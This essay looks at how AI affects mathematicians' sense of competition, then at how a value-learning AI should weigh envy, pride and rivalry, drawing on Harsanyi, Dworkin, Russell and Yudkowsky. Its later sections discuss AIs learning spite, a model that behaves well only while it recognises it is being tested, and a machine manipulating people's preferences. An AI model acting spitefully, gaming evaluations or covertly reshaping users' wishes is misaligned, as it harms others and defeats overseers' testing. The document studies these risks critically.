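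Chess organisers can hold tournaments for humans even though computers play better. Mathematicians can likewise hold contests for students, where the people who set the problems already know the answers. Competing to solve open problems is different, because once a machine has proved a theorem, no human can be the first to prove it.

A survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT suggests how much this matters to people starting out. Of the 268 early-career mathematicians who responded, most were graduate students and most answered before the October release. *New Survey* reports that about 70% said their chances of staying in mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9% said they had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said they would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

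These answers don't show how much of the unhappiness comes from losing a contest. In the same survey, 76% expected permanent academic posts to become harder to get, and worry about earning a living can reduce anyone's motivation. A student would also be unhappy if a human rival solved the problem first. People who were upset may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, many of whom were optimistic.

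Some of those in despair don't mention rank. *The end of the age of heroes* (Smith, 2026) quotes Kirwin Hampshire, for whom learning mathematics was closely tied to discovery and creation. Hampshire asks whether authors would go on writing if there were a library containing every possible book, like the Library of Babel in Jorge Luis Borges's story. Hampshire wanted to find something new, so being the best human mathematician wouldn't make up for losing the chance to do that.

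Machines may leave people some useful work. In Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before and that it may take a community of mathematicians to make sense of what AI produces. They could compete to give the clearest explanation of a proof, and one person's good explanation doesn't stop another from giving a better one. But this work would be useful only until machines could explain the proofs better too.

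For now, competition with machines may also be making mathematicians less open with one another. The Indian Express article *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* reports that doctoral students are anxious about discussing unfinished work in case AI beats them to the result. Chess players don't have this problem because no one else can win their game before they play it.

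Researchers could ask the same students what they would do with a secure income for life, to separate the love of mathematics from the need for a career. Some would presumably still spend a year on a problem that a machine could solve in days, as chess players still look for moves that a phone could find in a second. Others would give up because they had wanted to be first or to be needed, which a secure income would not provide.

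## How should an AI that learns human values treat the wish to be above others?

A student may ask an AI for help because she wants to be the first to prove a theorem, and a man may ask because he wants his neighbour's new shop to fail. The more capable AI becomes, the more it matters which of these wishes it helps fulfil.

Many researchers want AI systems to learn what people value instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes one way to do this, the assistance game. The machine's only job is to help a person get what they want, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with an estimate of the person's preferences and updates this estimate by observing what the person does, says and asks for. It also has to allow for human error, because if it treated every chess move as deliberate,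 it would infer that losing players want to lose.

An AI that learns human values would soon learn how much people care about being ahead of others. Russell lists relative preferences and positional goods among the problems researchers still have to solve, along with the preferences of evil people. Learning that someone has a wish doesn't settle whether the AI should act on it. Philosophers and economists faced the same problem when they asked which wishes a government should count.

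### Which wishes deserve to count?

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. In a 1977 paper, which Russell quotes in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he left out preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even though his test seems to count a sadist's preferences as much as anyone's. He argued that a utilitarian helps people out of goodwill towards everybody, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else.

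Harsanyi also corrected preferences for mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he says that what matters is what people would prefer if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. If a man with pneumonia asks for the wrong medicine, the preference that counts is the one he would have for the right medicine. Harsanyi also set aside preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception, such as a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable. These corrections would remove some rivalry. For example, a buyer might no longer want a house in a rich district after learning that it would soon look small.

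But a well-informed person can still want to win, and Harsanyi includes social status among people's basic wants. This is hard to reconcile with his rule against envy. He could say that wanting to rise is different from wanting others to fall. In a ranking, though, one person can rise only if another falls, so the two wishes differ only in what the person hopes for.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal preferences, about what people get themselves, and external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own. Dworkin called this double counting, and he objected to it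 whether the external preferences were kind or hostile. He thought voting can't separate the two kinds of preference, so people need rights to protect them from their neighbours' hostility.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that the town would count each person's preference only once, and that leaving out the admirers would mean not counting their preferences at all. Hart was right about the counting, but Dworkin's worry is better put as one about fairness, because counting the admirers' preferences gives popular people more influence over what they get than unpopular people have.

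In 1986 the political theorist Robert Goodin named the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering preferences". Laundering changes what goes into a decision, so a resident's envy wouldn't tip even a close choice about where to build a road. A system of rights instead blocks certain results, such as the theft of a neighbour's car, whatever anyone wants. Goodin argued that people may themselves want some of their preferences ignored. Someone ashamed of envying a sister, for example, might well be grateful if that envy didn't count.

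One objection is that excluding such wishes overrides what people want, which a theory based on preferences ought to respect. Heath (1988) argued that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own fundamental principles, with disturbing results for individual liberty. The objection is weak when the wish is to hurt somebody, because the victim has preferences too, but it is stronger when someone simply wants to be the best baker in town. Someone would also have to decide which wishes are envious. A person who resents the promotion of the boss's son may have good reason to, and an official with the power to decide could dismiss justified complaints as envy.

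Ng (1999) would count the happiness people get from seeing others happy, but not a concern for others that has no effect on their own happiness. If we apply the same rule to hostile attitudes, the pain of envy counts like any other unhappiness, while a wish for a stranger to fail counts for nothing if it doesn't affect the wisher's happiness. It seems right to count the pain of envy. The low earners in California who learned what their colleagues earned were less satisfied, and a machine that ignored this would be ignoring their unhappiness. Counting it doesn't commit the machine to cutting the colleagues' pay, since it could instead suggest a raise or explain why the pay differs.

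### Alice, Bob and their machine

Russell has proposed a version of Harsanyi's rule for AI. The slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* include the instruction to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", with sadism, pride and envy as examples. By negative altruism he means getting satisfaction from other people being worse off, even when one gains nothing else from it. Ordinary greed is different, because a greedy man who takes the largest slice of pie wants the pie itself and would be just as happy if there were plenty left for everyone.

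*Human Compatible* gives a formula that shows how pride and envy can have the same effect as sadism. Let a be Alice's own well-being, apart from any feelings about Bob, and let b be Bob's. Alice cares about Bob to degree C, envies him to degree E and takes pride in being ahead of him to degree P. Then

Alice's utility = a + Cb − E(b − a) + P(a − b),

which simplifies to

(1 + E + P)a + (C − E − P)b.

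If E and P together are greater than C, anything that harms Bob raises Alice's utility. Russell illustrates this with a story he heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who visited Bangladesh after a flood. Sachs offered his sympathy to a farmer who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children. The farmer replied that he was quite happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

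Suppose C, E and P are all 0.2, so Alice's utility is 1.4a − 0.2b. The table compares two outcomes, assuming Bob feels about Alice exactly as she feels about him.

| Outcome | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob both have 10 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Alice has 9 and Bob has 2 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 13.2 |

A machine that served only Alice would choose the second outcome, which costs her 1 unit of well-being and Bob 8. A machine that maximised the sum of their utilities would choose the first. It wouldn't need to exclude pride and envy to get this right, because they cancel out. When both people have the same coefficients, the sum is

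(1 + C)(a + b),

and E and P have disappeared. Excluding them would therefore change nothing.

Excluding pride and envy does make a difference when one person is more envious than the other. Suppose Bob cares about Alice to degree 0.2 but feels no pride or envy. The sum is 1.6a + 0.8b, so the machine gives Alice's well-being twice as much weight as Bob's. If it could provide either 10 units to Bob or 6 to Alice, it would choose Alice, since 9.6 is more than 8. Alice would benefit from her envy, which would give Bob a reason to start seeming envious too. With pride and envy excluded, both have a weight of 1.2, and Bob gets his 10 units.

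Excluding pride and envy also matters when the machine follows a rule other than adding up utilities. Suppose it maximizes the utility of the less satisfied person, and both people have the original coefficients. It can give Alice a well-being of 20 and Bob 5, or Alice 6 and Bob 4.5. Bob is the less satisfied in both cases, but his utility is higher in the second (5.1 rather than 3) because he has less to envy. The machine therefore chooses the second, although both people have lower well-being. If it ignores pride and envy, Bob's utility is 9 in the first case and 5.7 in the second, so it chooses the first.

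These examples make a good case for exclusion, but they depend on a formula that Russell calls somewhat oversimplified. In it, Alice's envy still affects her when she is ahead of Bob, adding to her pleasure just as pride does. It is more natural to suppose that envy hurts only people who are behind and pride pleases only people who are ahead. Alice's utility when she has 9 and Bob has 2 is then 9 + 0.4 + 1.4, or 10.8. This is less than the 12 she gets when they both have 10, so she no longer wants to give up a unit to bring him down.

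The same change affects the sum, which becomes

(1 + C)(a + b) − (E − P)D,

where D is the difference between Alice's well-being and Bob's. If envy is stronger than pride, counting them both makes the machine prefer equality. Let E be 0.35 and P be 0.2, so that envy is 1.75 times as strong, the same ratio by which people above outweighed people below in the British income data. Giving Alice 14 and Bob 4 produces a sum of 20.1, while giving each of them 8.5 produces 20.4. A machine that counted envy would choose equality here, and one that ignored it would prefer the first outcome, by 21.6 to 20.4. Zeroing out envy would thus leave Alice with three and a half times as much as Bob. Some people would accept that for the sake of the larger total, but it is hardly a victory over nastiness.

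Russell also doubts whether a machine could tell how much of each feeling a person has. Care and envy have opposite effects on a person's choices, so someone with a lot of both may behave like someone with a little care and no envy. Suppose C is 0.6 and E and P add up to 0.4. In the original formula, Alice's utility is then 1.4a + 0.2b, and she will give up 1 unit of her own well-being if Bob gains more than 7. A woman who felt no pride or envy and cared about Bob to degree 1/7 would make the same choices. Once the machine removes pride and envy, Alice cares about Bob more than four times as much as the other woman does, but the machine can't tell from their choices between a and b which of them it is helping.

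The AI could learn more from other behaviour. As Russell notes, people mostly envy visible things such as status and possessions. If Alice can't bear Bob's new car but drives him to hospital at three in the morning, she probably cares about him a good deal. Even so, *Human Compatible* is more hesitant than the slides. Russell says that pride and envy are so common that we should think very carefully about the results of ignoring them. He adds that they might be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others.

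### What would people keep if they thought it over?

An AI could also consider which wishes people would want it to count. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B.

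In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped because he hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, and he has made up the justification. But he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to someday hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. Before acting on any desire, the AI would check whether Fred wanted that desire included. This is close to Goodin's suggestion that people may want some of their preferences ignored.

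A lot of envy would probably fail this test, because envious people seldom admire themselves for it. Ambition might well pass, since a runner who has thought for years about why she wants to be champion may be glad that she wants it, and a devoted reader of Nietzsche may wish to be even more competitive.

Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's considered wishes strongly agree. A strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so if most people mildly preferred a world without championships and a minority loved them, the championships would probably survive. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would therefore stop a war over national honour more readily than it would remove everyone's competitive spirit.

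If ten people each want to be the sole champion, a wish Fredericks would call exclusionary, the AI can satisfy only one of them. But all ten may also want a fair championship to take place. The AI could then organise the contest without favouring anyone, which is roughly what we expect of a referee.

It is less clear that people would recognise themselves in the result. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know the final state of a huge grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the hunter learned enough to share the scientist's interest, he might no longer care about being chief. That leaves open whether the AI would have discovered what he wanted all along or described the wishes of a different man.

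The essay *CEV* adds that agreement becomes harder to find the further an AI extrapolates, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes. It recommends first finding what people agree on now, then extrapolating from that. This order could determine what happens to rivalry. People today might agree on fair rules and a limit on the harm rivals may do, and an AI could work out what those rules should become. If it extrapolated each person's ideal self first, some might become saints without ambition and others Homeric heroes, and they would agree on much less.

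### Evolved wishes and moral display

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it came out. The paper instead starts by defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution has given us as social animals. Some serve the individual, such as the wish for all the money in every bank vault in town. Others, such as a sense of fairness, allow people to live together. Human values clearly rank human survival above extinction but give little guidance on many smaller choices.

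The desire for rank almost certainly belongs among these values, since men of higher status have had somewhat more children in many societies. A commenter on the essay objected that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, and that an AI with these values would be unsafe. The author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. But if Boehm is right, the wish to dominate and the dislike of being dominated are both widespread. A machine can't determine which of them to serve when they conflict just by knowing where they came from.

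The evolutionary approach is more helpful when a wish no longer suits its environment. People came to love sugar and fat when these were scarce, and many now eat enough of them to become ill. The essay suggests that an AI could look for an easy remedy, such as a better weight-loss drug, and otherwise discuss with us what we would want on reflection. Comparing oneself with the richest and most beautiful people in the world may be a similar case, since our ancestors never met such people. An AI could help people pay less attention to them and find groups that value what they themselves do, without weakening their wish for esteem.

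All of these proposals rely at some point on people's moral judgement. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that this judgement is independent of rivalry. Dai thinks morality is largely a status game, and that people avoid discussing this because admitting it would lower their status. Dai draws on the writer Will Storr, who thinks that groups give members status for displaying what the group considers virtue, and that people then experience the group's rules as facts. Dai also thinks very few people are unsure about morality and eager to work it out, though many AI researchers imagine that everyone is. If most people asked an obedient AI to make them more moral, they might partly mean that they wanted fewer doubts about what they already believed.

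Storr's evidence is uneven. He mentions a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. But most living donors give a kidney to a relative or friend, which is hard to do anonymously, so the figure does little to show that donors want praise. The way moral views change over time supports him better. Storr points out that Marie Stopes, a birth control pioneer whom many people still admire, also held eugenic and antisemitic views that would ruin her reputation today.

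If Dai is right, reflection with the help of AI could make some rivalries worse. Two groups whose members gain status by condemning the other group might both become more certain of their views and better at arguing for them. Dai also asks what will happen when everybody has an AI adviser to help them play such status games. The result could resemble the contest between ten equal rivals, with each side spending resources on cleverer arguments and nobody gaining an advantage.

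Still, a moral belief can be true even if people gain status by holding it. Campaigners against slavery admired one another for their views, and those views were right. The status game is a reason to distrust what people say about their values in public. A machine could ask them in private and see whether their answers changed. Even then, people may still be trying to impress the imaginary audience that Storr thinks we carry around with us.

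### Machines that want others to lose

A machine can learn that someone is envious without becoming envious. Russell says that a suitably designed machine could study sadistic demons without behaving like them. But developers train many AI systems partly by having them imitate people, and a system trained that way could pick up people's envy along with knowledge of it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing very bad outcomes from AI, examines this danger in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. The paper defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. An AI might learn spite by imitation, for instance if the people demonstrating a task often retaliate when they gain nothing by it.

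Training on relative performance might also teach an AI to harm others. Suppose two systems would each score 10 points, and one of them can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. It then has 9 and its rival has 7. If the developers keep whichever system scores higher, they will select the one that did the damage. If they reward each system for its own score, giving up the point is a mistake. A system trained on millions of such contests might learn to harm others whenever it can, even when it isn't being scored.

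Spite can also be useful because it frightens others. People may give way to a negotiator known to accept any loss to punish an insult. Finally, a system may apply a useful habit where it doesn't help. Revenge among humans probably evolved to deter attackers, but people also take revenge when it deters no one.

The group worries that a spiteful AI would be less willing to settle disputes. Most negotiators see only a loss when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, but a spiteful one takes comfort in what the other side has lost. The group also worries about excessive concern for honour or status, which it considers a related danger. An AI that cared about its own rank might refuse a good compromise, as governments sometimes do, to avoid looking weak.

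To prevent spite, the group suggests judging systems on absolute performance, rewarding them for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games in training with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could also filter the human examples that a system imitates. But some punishment is useful, because an AI that never retaliated might be easy to exploit. It's also impossible to tell from a single refusal to cooperate whether an AI is spiteful or sensibly protecting someone. The group thinks efforts to reduce spite are moderately more likely to help than to harm, but it isn't confident that they would work on an AI whose other goals had already gone wrong.

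Researchers would need a way to measure spite in AI systems, as they already have for people. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning games, which test whether players will pay to make others worse off. Chen, Hansen and Lu's *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes using economic games to estimate language models' preferences, then retraining the models towards better ones. In a first trial, this changed a leading model's measured preferences and improved its safety behaviour in settings outside the training. Testers could likewise use a money-burning game to see whether a model gives up points merely to lower a rival's. A model that recognised the test might behave well only while it lasted, so testers would also have to observe models in ordinary negotiations.

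Some researchers would give AI systems certain human social feelings. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the questions of which of these instincts to include and what determines the virtues an AI takes pride in. Pride in being honest might help keep a machine honest, but pride in being more honest than people would give it a reason to be pleased when they lied.

### A record, a daughter and a football team

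A rule that excludes pride and envy is hard to apply. Suppose a runner is proud of holding the national record for 1,500 metres. A machine that ignored all her pride would treat the record as no more important to her than any other fast time. But she may have trained for fifteen years to get it, and wanting to keep it needn't involve ill will towards anyone.

The machine could learn what a record-holding runner's pride consists of by asking how she would feel if a younger runner broke her record. If she would be sorry for a week and then congratulate the younger runner, she wants to be first but doesn't want the other runner harmed. The machine can help both of them train. If she asks it to invent a doping allegation, it should refuse. A machine that excluded her pride from her values would be right to reject the allegation but wrong to disregard the record, which is part of what she values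 in her life.

An AI that counts people's wishes for their loved ones' happiness gives extra weight to those who are loved. If a girl has five relatives who each care about her to degree 0.2, every unit of well-being she gains adds 1 for herself and 1 for her relatives, so it counts twice as much as a unit for an orphan whom nobody loves. Excluding envy and malice does not correct this. Dworkin's rule does, because it excludes all external preferences, including a father's wish for his daughter to be happy. Ignoring such kind wishes seems perverse, and Harsanyi uses parents' sacrifices as an example of true altruism. A public machine that shares out medicine nevertheless has good reason to follow Dworkin and leave out love as well as hatred, although Ng would still have it count the relatives' grief if the girl died.

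The father's own assistant is in a different position, because we expect it to be at least somewhat partial to him and his family. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a perfectly impartial household robot that refuses to make dinner because people in Somalia need its help more, and points out that nobody would buy one. The father may fairly ask his assistant to teach his daughter mathematics before a competitive entrance exam, even though her success will cost another child a place. That child's loss is a side effect he might regret. But he may not ask the assistant to send the other child to the wrong building on the morning of the exam. The result for the other child could be the same, so a machine that looked only at well-being couldn't tell the two requests apart. The assistant has to consider what the father is trying to do and whether the means are fair.

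Sport is even harder for a rule based on harm to handle, because supporters openly hope that the other side will lose. Harsanyi says a fan is delighted when a favourite team wins because the fan already wanted it to win, and he doesn't suggest that this desire is malicious. A machine that ignored the desire couldn't explain why crowds turn out to watch matches.

The machine would also misunderstand the supporters if it tried to get them the win they wanted. If it served both sets of supporters, it couldn't make both teams win, and neither set would want it to fix the match. As a note in *Human Compatible* explains, people can prefer one outcome to another and still prefer the worse outcome to getting the better one with a machine's help. The supporters want their team to win by playing well, so the machine can give them what they want only by not interfering.

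### Removing the wish, serving it or leaving it alone

A machine can leave Alice's envy out of its calculations, or it can change Alice so that she no longer feels envy. Russell proposes the first. But he also warns, in *If We Succeed*, that a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Envy and ambition would be obvious targets, because building Alice a house as large as Bob's takes months, while persuading her not to mind having a smaller one might take a few well-chosen conversations.

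Alice might be happier afterwards, but her satisfaction wouldn't show that the change was good for her, since the citizens of *Brave New World* are satisfied too. If a machine removed the wish to excel from everyone, nobody would be left to miss it, so a mistake would be very hard to discover. That is a strong reason not to make such a change without people's consent. A slower and more open change would be easier to accept. Russell suggests that living with purely altruistic machines might teach people to be less proud and envious, as good company sometimes does.

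An AI that tried to satisfy everyone's wish to be above others would soon run out of top positions to give. It could let everyone believe they had come first, but Harsanyi points out that people want real success and respect, not the illusion of them. In a discussion with Dai, one researcher suggested that an AI could give each person a private world, filled with people the AI had created or with others who chose to join. When asked to describe a personal utopia, the same researcher included having high status, to the extent that not everyone could have it. The AI could provide this by creating people of lower status, which the researcher agreed could be bad.

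It would be bad for the created people if they could feel. If they couldn't, their admiration would be worth little, just as Hegel's master gets little from the recognition of a slave he doesn't see as an equal. Contests between real people who want to compete avoid both problems. A machine can match opponents of equal strength, keep the stakes low and make sure losers keep their health care. It can also help people find different things to be good at, though some still won't come first at any of them. None of this would satisfy someone who wants to humiliate an unwilling neighbour, but a machine has no reason to satisfy that wish.

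The remaining option is to let people decide for themselves. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to look far beyond people's present wishes, but he thought humans should not do this when helping one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the person helping him should accept his decision. The same rule suits a machine that helps one person with their own life. It may tell Alice that a promotion probably won't make her as happy as she expects, but it should help her apply if she still wants to.

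But one person's decision to compete can change the choices open to others, as in Frank's race for larger houses. So the families on a street also need to be able to choose rules together, such as a limit on the size of new houses. A machine could work out which limits most of them would accept, and it could help a family that found the street too competitive move to another one.

Wishes about one's own character are easier to leave to individuals. If Alice asks a machine to help her stop envying Bob, it can help her, as a doctor helps a smoker who wants to quit. If Bob asks it to secretly make her stop, it should refuse, even if it calculates that both would be happier.
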